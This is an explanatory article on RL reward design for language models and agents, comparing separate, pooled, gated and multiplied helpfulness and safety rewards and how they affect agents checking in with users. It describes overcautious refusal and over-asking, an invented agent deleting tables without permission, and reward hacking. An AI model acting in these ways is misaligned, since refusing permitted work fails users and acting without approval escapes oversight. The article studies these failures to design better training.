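# Separate reward models and gated rewards for helpfulness and safety, and whether they keep AI agents checking in with users

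## Rewards, check-ins and the pressure to finish the task

Late in the training of a language model, developers score its outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They can use one score for everything they care about, or separate scores for helpfulness, safety and perhaps whether the model asked before acting. If they use separate scores, they need a rule for combining them. The two best-known uses of separate scores date from 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one scoring model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score when a reply looked risky. Safe RLHF increased helpfulness while keeping a harm score under a limit.

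Both projects dealt with chatbots. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. It works through many steps, and a good one sometimes stops partway to ask the user something. Training that rewards finished tasks can weaken this habit. Whether separate scores would preserve it depends on how the scores combine.

### From scores to behavior

Reinforcement learning treats the model in training as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next output or action a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the patterns that earned more points become more frequent. A language model starts with a large advantage because it can already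 write, but it goes through the same loop of trying, being scored and adjusting. One complete try is a *rollout*, which for a chatbot is a prompt and its reply, and for an agent is all the messages, tool calls and results until the task ends.

Some scores come from a program, for instance one that runs a test suite on the agent's code. Where no program can judge, developers train a *reward model* on human choices. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, read two replies and picked the better one. The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in this form, with r for the score of a reply:

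P(reply 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that a person chooses one reply over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring reply has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, in practice by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen reply. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. This is harmless when there is only one reward model, but it makes adding the scores of two models awkward.

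A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy can drift toward outputs that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, by which they meant high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people.

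A raw score isn't enough to determine whether an output should become more or less probable, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The update therefore depends on the *advantage*, the amount by which an output did better than expected. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, a second network called the *critic* provides the expectation by learning to predict how much reward is still to come. If the result beats the prediction, the update makes the tokens (small pieces of text) that led to it more probable, and if it falls short, less probable. PPO also clips the gain from shifting a token's probability very far in one update.

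GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, write it, with R for a rollout's score:

advantage of rollout i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The groups are small, often between four and eight rollouts. In the plain version every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a question at step three gets credit or blame for whatever happened at step thirty.

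### Asking as an action

A *check-in* is an agent's pause in the middle of a task to ask the user a question, seek confirmation or hand back control. Training algorithms treat it like any other action. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a tool named ask_user alongside the tools for searching and reading code, and the user's reply was returned like any other tool output. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) let a model choose at each turn between thinking, asking and answering. In both designs, the policy assigns a probability to asking, which training can raise or lower.

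Deployed agents work in much the same way. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models describes cases where Claude needs to "check in with users", such as to get permission to delete files or to ask which database to use for a new project. Execution stops until the user answers. The user can approve the step, change it, refuse it or send the agent in a different direction.

Agents check in with users for several reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on half a million completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used Claude to classify why it had stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests that it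 can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, though Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

A reward for finishing the task affects an agent's requests for clarification and its requests for approval very differently, even though the two look alike in a log.

### What a completion reward does to questions

The *completion reward*, the part of the reward that depends only on whether, or how well, the task was finished, can favor asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a game around requests such as "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model earns +1 for naming the right object and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. If two jackets fit the description, a guess is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while asking one question that settles the matter and then answering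 correctly earns 0.9. If only one jacket fits, answering at once earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9. A policy therefore earns the most by asking only when the request is ambiguous, even without a special bonus for questions.

This works because the user always answers and tells the truth, and the answer always makes success more likely. In general, according to Huang and colleagues, the value of a question is how much better the task turns out if the agent asks than if it proceeds without asking, measured from the same point in the task and with the same policy. A success that follows a question is weak evidence that the question helped, since the agent might have succeeded anyway.

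Under the same measure, an agent can only lose by asking for permission, unless going ahead would have made the task itself fail. The agent already knows how to do the job, so a "yes" doesn't help it finish and uses up a turn, which leaves it slightly worse off if turns are capped or penalized. A "no" is far worse, because the task stays unfinished and the completion reward is close to zero. The score doesn't count the harm that the user prevents by refusing. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on underspecified tasks, makes the related point that asking for clarification can be the right step while the task remains incomplete, so a count of unfinished tasks doesn't distinguish good judgment from failure.

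An outcome reward may be too weak to teach an agent even to ask for plain clarification. When Li and colleagues removed the two reward terms that dealt with questions, their trained model asked on only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. But when Sun and colleagues took the question term out of their reward, their agents asked more and more questions that took the user effort to answer, relying on the user for things they could have looked up. These results are compatible because a completion reward favors whatever makes the agent more likely to finish the task, which can mean pestering a user who readily supplies answers or keeping quiet when the user might say no.

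### Why a bonus for every question fails

Rewarding every check-in, the obvious fix, teaches the policy to always ask. This leads to *over-asking*, which means checking in when the agent could have found the answer itself or already had permission. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, penalizes an agent that repeats a question, asks for something the task already states, or asks many questions for little improvement. A question can also be new and sound sensible but still be useless. Huang and colleagues give the example of a traveler choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveler prefers reveals something about the traveler but doesn't help the agent decide which flight to book.

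A close parallel comes from an experiment on tool calls in chemistry, where no user was involved. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested several rewards, including one that gave credit for necessary calls and no penalty for extra ones. Under that reward, the model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when only 3.15 were needed, and 97% of attempts ran out of calls before giving an answer. Once the reward took account of superfluous calls, the number fell to about three. Unlike tool calls, questions to a user also take up the user's time and patience, and a reward that ignores this can encourage the same behavior.

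Researchers have therefore made rewards for asking questions conditional. Li and colleagues add 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query and subtract 0.3 if it doesn't. If the query is clear, they subtract 0.3 for asking and add nothing for answering directly. Someone must first label each query as ambiguous or clear. Sun and colleagues grade questions by how much effort they demand of the user. They add 0.05 if all the model's questions were easy to answer and subtract 0.5 for each one the user would have to research.

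Current agents often fail to ask about missing requirements, yet they ask about ones the user has already stated. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Users most often left requirements unsaid in tasks that involved finding information, but only two models asked a question in more than 5% of those cases: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 23.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 11.8%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked across the benchmark, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned a missing one. The reward therefore has to distinguish check-ins that were needed from those that weren't, because raising or lowering the overall rate of questions would not fix the problem.

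### Four rollouts

Suppose someone has built a decent scorer for check-ins and now has to combine it with the completion reward. In an invented example, a user tells an agent to clean up a database that someone may still be using. During training, the agent produces four rollouts, and each receives a completion score and a check-in score between 0 and 1.

In rollout A, the agent asks whether anyone still needs the old tables, gets a go-ahead and finishes the task. It loses a little of its completion score for the extra turns. In B, it asks, learns that a colleague may be using the tables, and hands the task back. In C, it deletes the tables without asking and finishes. It gets the full completion score whether or not the colleague needed them. In D, it starts deleting without asking and fails partway. The last three columns give the combined score, completion plus w times check-in, for three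 values of the weight w.

| Rollout | Completion | Check-in | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, finishes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| B: asks, hands back | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| C: doesn't ask, finishes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| D: doesn't ask, fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The desired order is A, B, C, D. B ranks above C because the user can resume an unfinished cleanup tomorrow but may not be able to recover deleted data.

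With the completion reward alone, C scores highest. The two rollouts that ask average 0.5, below the 0.55 average of the two that don't, even though one of those two failed. GRPO converts the four scores into advantages of roughly +0.72 for A, −0.85 for B, +1.24 for C and −1.11 for D. The update would discourage B, the careful handback, almost as strongly as D, the botched deletion.

Adding the check-in score changes the order in two stages. A beats C once w exceeds 0.25, where 0.8 + 0.9w becomes greater than 1.0 + 0.1w. B beats C only once w exceeds 1, where 0.2 + 0.9w becomes greater than 1.0 + 0.1w. Between those two values, an agent that asks and gets a yes scores higher than one that goes ahead without asking, but an agent that asks and accepts a no still scores lower. At w = 0.5, the group average is 0.775, so GRPO makes B's behavior less likely and C's more likely, even though A scores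 highest.

Setting w to 1.5 would put this group in the right order, but the same weight applies to every other task in training, including those where the agent already has all the permission it needs. At that weight, an error of 0.4 in the check-in score cancels 0.6 of the completion score. If the check-in scorer gives 0.9 to a needless question, asking and handing back an easy task earns 1.55 while doing the task earns 1.15, so the agent learns to return work it should have done. A lower weight would reduce the effect of such errors but leave B unprotected.

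## Training separate scorers for helpfulness and safety

A developer training a reward model can ask annotators which of two replies is better overall, or ask separately which is more helpful and which is safer. If the questions are separate, whoever writes the rule for combining the helpfulness and safety scores decides how to weigh safety against helpfulness, instead of annotators deciding case by case.

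In the database example, an annotator ranking whole rollouts could put B, which asks and hands the task back, directly above C, which deletes the tables without asking. Annotators who judged completion and checking in separately would rank B and C in opposite orders on the two criteria, and the final order would depend on the combination rule. Separate scoring therefore loses some information about how people weigh trade-offs. But each judgment may become easier to make, and the developer can inspect and limit each score individually.

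### Llama 2's two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, some for helpfulness and some for safety, with separate guidelines for each type. For safety, Meta told annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, meant to draw out unsafe replies. Annotators also marked how much better their chosen reply was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure".

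The safety comparisons also included a label for whether each reply was safe. Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe reply over a safe one, because they expected people to prefer the safer reply. In 18% of the remaining pairs, the preferred reply was safe and the other wasn't. Both replies were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%, so in 82% of the safety data the label doesn't distinguish the two replies, and the choice between them depends on finer differences.

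Both reward models started from a version of the chat model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. This gave the scorer the same knowledge as the model it was scoring. Otherwise it might reward made-up facts that it couldn't recognize as false. The loss that training minimized was the Bradley-Terry loss with one addition, a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

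Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The margin grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. Meta tried two sets of margins, and the larger set used 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. If the chosen reply already scores two points higher, the loss without a margin is 0.13, which leaves training little to correct. A margin of 3 raises the loss to 1.31, so training keeps widening the gap.

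The larger margin improved the helpfulness model only slightly, raising its accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. It also pushed scores toward the two extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts. These shifts also matter in designs that add or compare the outputs of two scorers, because changing how one scorer spreads its scores changes its weight relative to the other.

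Both models were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety comparisons. The safety model's mix was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and a public Anthropic dataset, and 10% helpfulness comparisons, which helped most on pairs where both replies were safe. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, along with safety comparisons and open-source data. The table gives the share of held-out pairs in which each model scored the annotators' chosen reply higher.

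| Reward model | Meta Safety test | Meta Helpful test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Specializing made a clearer difference on the helpfulness test, where the helpfulness model led by seven points, than on the safety test, where the safety model led by only 1.7. The safety gap is small partly because most of the test's pairs are hard to rank. The safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when only one reply was safe, but only 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Its lead grew to 4.4 points on pairs where annotators saw a significant difference between the replies.

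Touvron and colleagues argue that using two models makes the task easier, because a single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as rank the replies. They may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for that claim because they compare two models trained on different data mixes. The helpfulness model, which is closer to a pooled model, did almost as well as the safety model on safety and much better on helpfulness.

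Touvron and colleagues added a second term to the separate safety model's loss, based on the safe/unsafe labels. Ranking accuracy hardly moved, from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe replies scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The lower scores for unsafe replies matter more than ranking accuracy because Llama 2's combination rule compares the safety score with a fixed threshold, so scores must be comparable across prompts.

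Separate scores also show why a reply was rated well or badly. An explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme received 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run received 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. An equal-weight average would give these replies 0.60 and 0.58, making them look almost the same.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

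In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the same replies for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of replies separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, treating the two as independent. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a full, well-organized answer ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. In Llama 2's data, each pair has only one ranking, so such a conflict can only show up later, when the helpfulness and safety reward models score the same reply.

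Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

This is the most direct evidence that separation helps at the annotation stage. Annotators may disagree about overall preferences partly because they are confused, which clearer questions fix, and partly because they differ over how much helpfulness a given risk is worth. But separate questions don't resolve those differences, and the developer's choice of rule replaces the annotators' varied opinions.

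From the helpfulness rankings, Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model. From the harm rankings and safety labels they trained a *cost model*, whose score, C, should be kept low. For a pair of replies its loss is:

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more × C_more) − log σ(s_less × C_less)

"More" and "less" mark the more and less harmful reply, and s is +1 if annotators labeled a reply harmful and −1 if they labeled it harmless. The first term is the usual ranking loss, and the other two set where zero falls on the scale.

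Dai and colleagues derive them by imagining a reply on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a reply with cost C is more harmful than this imagined one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). Training raises that probability for replies that annotators labeled harmful and lowers it for those they labeled harmless. Nobody has to write the boundary reply, because only its cost enters the formula.

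Suppose two harmful replies have costs of 3 and 1. The ranking term depends only on the gap of two points, and the other two terms add 0.36 to the loss. If we subtract four from both costs, giving −1 and −3, the ranking term stays the same, but the other two terms now add 4.36 because negative costs mark both harmful replies as safe. An ordinary reward model could shift all its scores by the same amount without changing its loss. Because the cost model can't, a developer can set a limit on its output and know roughly what the limit means.

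Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and fitted new models in each. The cost model put 95.62% of replies on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. An error rate of about one in seven, as in the later rounds, is high for a score that is supposed to mark a limit. The model's ranking accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%. The second round was the first in which researchers attacked the model to find new prompts, so the remaining cases may have been harder to classify.

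The rankings still add information that the labels lack, because a reply can be clearly unsafe and yet less harmful than another. The ranking term lets the cost model score that difference, so the policy can be trained toward the less harmful reply. When Dai and colleagues trained a policy against the output of a plain safety classifier instead of the cost model, harmlessness improved much less.

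Later projects also trained separate models for helpfulness and safety, but changed the training method. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reused the cost-model loss to train a model for evaluating its results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies and its safety model on individual replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labeled only as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek checked R1's reasoning as well as its final answer for harm.

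### The case for one pooled model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately, but trained one model on both. Crowdworkers at Anthropic either sought help from a chatbot and picked the more helpful reply, or tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the same arrangement for its comparison models.

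A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on the other kind, as one would expect if the more helpful reply to a harmful request is usually the more harmful one. Models trained on both kinds learned both. Bai and colleagues varied the share of each kind in steps of 10 percentage points, always with 42,000 comparisons in total, and found that the exact mix mattered less for larger models. They also found that raising the weight of harmlessness comparisons in the loss from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

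Their explanation is that a pooled model may first identify the kind of prompt and then score the reply accordingly. If so, a large enough network does internally what Llama 2 did with two models and a rule. How much pooling reduces accuracy also depends on which aims are combined. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, large models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness interfere because the same reply sometimes scores well on one and badly on the other. For an agent, pooling task completion with requests for clarification might therefore reduce accuracy only a little, while pooling task completion with requests for approval could reduce it more.

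A pooled score makes some failures harder to notice. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this by plotting scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. The policy had reached the top of the range on harmlessness, where a flat refusal is enough, but could still improve on helpfulness. Training with more helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Separating scores by prompt worked because each prompt was mainly about one aim. An agent has to both complete the task and check in with the user in the same rollout, and a single score doesn't show how well it did on each.

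The data collection made matters worse because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, which taught the model what to avoid but not what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan, but the data contained little guidance on how to do that. Comparisons that only flag agents for going ahead without permission would similarly fail to show what a good question looks like.

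Meta seems to have returned to a single reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one "covering different capabilities", trained on all the preference data that remained after filtering. Meta also dropped the margin from the loss because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. The switch to one model suggests that Meta didn't regard separate reward models as essential, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

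### Pooled and separate models on the same data

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this more closely in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, covering three sizes from each of two model families, three training mixes (helpful, harmless and pooled) and three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind each model was trained on.

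| Base model | Helpful only | Harmless only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

In the newer SmolLM2 family, pooling led to a loss of about six points at the smallest size, four at the middle size and one at the largest. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding about scale. The GPT-2 family has no such trend, and its largest model lost about as much as the smallest SmolLM2, so size alone doesn't guarantee a small loss.

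The single-aim models look less impressive on tests that mix requests to refuse with requests to answer. XSTest, one such test, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words. The harmless-only models scored the refusal higher on 98.7% of the harmful prompts, but scored the answer higher on just 5.8% of the harmless ones. For the helpful-only models, the figures were 11.5% and 91.4%, and for the pooled models, 86.1% and 63.9%. The pooled models did worse than the better specialist on each type of prompt, but only they had learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With two separate scorers, the rule that combines their scores has to make that distinction, and Llama 2's rule relied partly on tags that marked risky prompts in advance.

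Pooling sharply reduced accuracy on some tests. On a set of dangerous requests, the harmless-only models correctly favored the refusal 95.8% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the pooled models. Tanwar and Atanasova summarize such losses with a retention score, which is the pooled model's accuracy on the test items that at least one single-aim model got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. These figures probably overstate the advantage of separate models, because they count an item as correct for the pair if either model gets it right, even if the two disagree and nobody could have known which to believe.

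Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the neurons most active for one aim were among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the pooled model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one aim changed accuracy by about a point at most. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-aim model into the pooled one. On harmlessness tests, activity from one model tended to raise the pooled model's accuracy and activity from the other tended to lower it, which suggests that the aims were competing for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests, the effect was close to zero.

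All of these models are small. For a large reward model, I expect full separation to improve accuracy modestly, and I think the better reasons for it are a usable zero point and scores that can be read individually.

### One network with several heads

A design between the two extremes uses one shared network with several output layers, or *heads*, each producing its own score. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind for models that take both images and text. GPT-4o rated each reply from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and assigned each aim a weight for that query. It repeated this five times per reply, and the procedure then shifted weight toward the aim with the more consistent ratings.

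Wen and colleagues compared three layouts. The first had a single head for the overall score. The second trained the helpfulness and harmlessness heads, froze them, and then trained a small network to combine their outputs. The third trained all the heads together, including one for the weighted overall score, with this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × ranking loss on the overall score + λ × squared error on all the scores

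λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between ranking pairs correctly and matching the labeled scores. On pairs whose labeled scores differed by at least 2, the single head ranked 79.1% correctly by overall score, the two-stage version 85.5%, and the jointly trained version 96.3%. Joint training also improved ranking accuracy on the separate scores, from 92.6% to 94.6% for helpfulness and from 87.9% to 92.6% for harmlessness.

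According to a theorem in the paper, joint training has a strictly lower expected error than either alternative if the reward function is differentiable. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how much information data provide about a model's parameters. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels both provide information about the shared network's parameters, so using them together makes the parameter estimates less variable. However, a strict improvement requires more than differentiability, because an extra label that provided no information about those parameters would leave the error unchanged. The proof also addresses random error in the estimates, not the problem Tanwar and Atanasova observed, where a network is too small to serve two conflicting aims.

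None of the three layouts in the experiment used a fully separate network for each aim, as Llama 2 did. The results therefore suggest that several heads work better than one, but not that they beat Llama 2's design. The paper's ablation removes stages of training to see what each contributes, but it keeps the heads in place, so it can't show how much they improved the final policy.

In training, the policy received only the weighted overall score. The separate scores helped shape the reward model and let developers inspect it. Unlike in an ordinary blend, the weights vary with the query. For the database agent, checking in could get a high weight when a request involves deletion and a low one when it involves formatting a report. But the agent may discover only at step twelve that a colleague is using the tables, and a weight chosen from the opening request would not reflect that.

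### What a check-in scorer has to judge

A harm scorer can usually work from the prompt and the reply. For example, instructions for building a weapon are harmful whatever the model did beforehand. A check-in scorer has to assess whether the agent needed to ask the user a question at that moment, and the question's wording is often not enough to tell.

In rollout A, the agent asks whether anyone still needs the old tables and gets a check-in score of 0.9. The same question would be over-asking and deserve a low score if the user's first message had said that the whole team had moved to the new tables and the old ones could go. It would also deserve a low score if a file the agent had already opened listed the tables' current users, or if the agent asked only after deleting the tables. To tell these cases apart, the scorer needs the full history of the task: what the user has authorized, what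 the agent has found or could easily find, and what it is about to do.

The scorer also has to account for questions the agent should have asked but didn't. Rollout C contains no check-in to rate, and its final message may be a polite report of a successful cleanup. The scorer must find the step before the deletion where the agent should have stopped, which requires judging what would have happened if it had asked. Huang and colleagues define the value of a question by a similar comparison, but the scorer must consider harm to the user as well as the result of the task.

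The methods used for safety carry over only in part. Annotators could rank rollouts separately for completion and for checking in, and a loss like the cost model's could give acceptable and unacceptable decisions scores of opposite sign. But no single behavior should always score well on checking in, the way a refusal almost always does on harm, so the labels have to judge each decision in context. Training pairs would need to include the same question where it was necessary and where it was a nuisance, and the same action taken without asking, both with and without prior permission. Otherwise a scorer could reach high accuracy just by detecting question marks, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to add them.

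## Gates and products: letting one score decide whether another counts

Adding scores lets a high completion score make up for a missing check-in. In the database example, the check-in weight had to exceed 1 before rollout B, the careful handback, beat rollout C, the deletion without asking. A *gate* prevents this by letting one score count only when another passes a threshold. A product of the scores has a similar but more gradual effect, because multiplying a high score by one close to zero gives a low result. Either score can decide whether the other counts, and for check-ins that choice matters more than whether the cutoff is sharp or gradual.

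### Llama 2's rule

For every reply in training, Meta computed a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and kept one of them:

combined score = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

combined score = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tags marked prompts that might draw out unsafe replies, and helpfulness never counts on those prompts. On all other prompts, the safety score is only a filter, so a reply with a safety score of 0.90 and one with 0.16 both receive their helpfulness scores, and the first gets no credit for being safer.

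Two further steps turn the combined score into a reward. The logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the squeezing of the reward model's raw output into the range from 0 to 1. It maps 0.15 to −1.73, 0.5 to 0 and 0.98 to 3.89, which stretches differences near the ends of the scale. *Whitening* then shifts and rescales the results so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of one. Finally, Meta subtracted the penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

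reward = whiten(logit(combined score)) − β × KL divergence

β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Touvron and colleagues found that whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty. Without it, a reward model that spread its scores twice as widely would make the same β half as strong.

The threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. The precision means that 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe and the other 11% were false alarms. The recall means that 55% of all unsafe replies fell below the threshold, so about 45% passed.

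The explanation of a Ponzi scheme that scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness would pass the gate. It would earn 0.98 on an untagged prompt but only 0.21 on a tagged one, so the method relies heavily on tags to keep unsafe replies from earning a helpfulness score. Meta's safety data came largely from adversarial prompts, many of which presumably had tags in training, so the share of unsafe replies that earned a helpfulness score was probably lower than 45%.

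The rule can also make the reward jump at the safety threshold. If a reply's safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward can rise from 0.14 to 0.98. Because a reply below the threshold receives its safety score as its reward, an unsafe reply can receive 0.14 while a safe but useless one receives 0.05.

### The four rollouts at the gate

In the table below, the check-in score replaces the safety score and the completion score replaces the helpfulness score. The gated scores leave out the logit, the whitening and the drift penalty. The last column shows the product of the two scores.

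| Rollout | Completion | Check-in | Gate, untagged | Gate, tagged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, finishes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B: asks, hands back | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C: doesn't ask, finishes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| D: doesn't ask, fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

On an untagged task, A and B pass the gate and keep their completion scores, while C and D fail it and receive their check-in scores. This produces the desired order without any weight tuning, except that C and D tie. But B ranks above C only because B's completion score of 0.2 is higher than C's check-in score of 0.1. If B had handed the task back earlier, with a completion score of 0.05, it would have ranked last.

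A veto fixes this by giving every rollout that fails the gate a score of zero. *CARE* (2026) multiplies a reply's reward by a series of pass/fail checks, so one failure reduces the reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a softer version for checklists. The reward drops to zero if a reply fails one essential item or only partly meets two, and additional items count only if the reply passes this test. If a required check-in were an essential item, C and D would earn 0 and B would keep its 0.2. B would then beat C whenever B had made any progress.

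Even with the right order, training may not encourage B. The untagged scores average 0.3, so GRPO gives advantages of about +1.71 to A, −0.34 to B and −0.69 to C and D. The update makes B's behavior less likely, though by less than C's. This is partly because A's user said yes and B's didn't, so B is penalized for an answer it couldn't control. If every rollout that asked had received a no, the group would compare handing back with deleting anyway, and B would score higher.

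On a tagged task, A and B both score 0.9. The agent gains nothing by finishing, so it could learn to ask one good question and then hand the task back no matter what the user says.

Chatbots trained on safety alone do something similar by refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, earned a reward of 1 for each reply that a safety classifier judged safe and 0 for any other. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so a refusal was often acceptable. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but its refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%.

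A second version of the reward used three cases:

- an unsafe reply earned its helpfulness score or −10, whichever was lower
- a refusal earned its helpfulness score or −5, whichever was lower
- any other reply earned its helpfulness score

Refusals fell to 5.3%. One judging model rated 86.5% of the replies safe and another 98.1%, up from 47.5% and 64.7% before training. The cap of −10 prevents an unsafe reply from earning a good score by being helpful, and the cap of −5 stops the model from falling back on refusals. An agent developer could copy both caps, but a cap on handbacks would have to cover only unnecessary ones, because a cap on every handback would also apply to B.

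### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

A hard gate gives all failures the same reward, so an agent that asks a vague question too late may get the same zero as one that never asks. GRPO can't learn from the difference between them if their rewards are equal. Multiplying the scores instead keeps that difference in the reward.

OpenAI used a product when it trained GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, the reward for a reply is:

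r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or clear violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and a reply can score high in two ways. *Direct helpfulness* means doing what the user asked. *Indirect helpfulness* means serving the user's underlying goals in another way, such as by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives.

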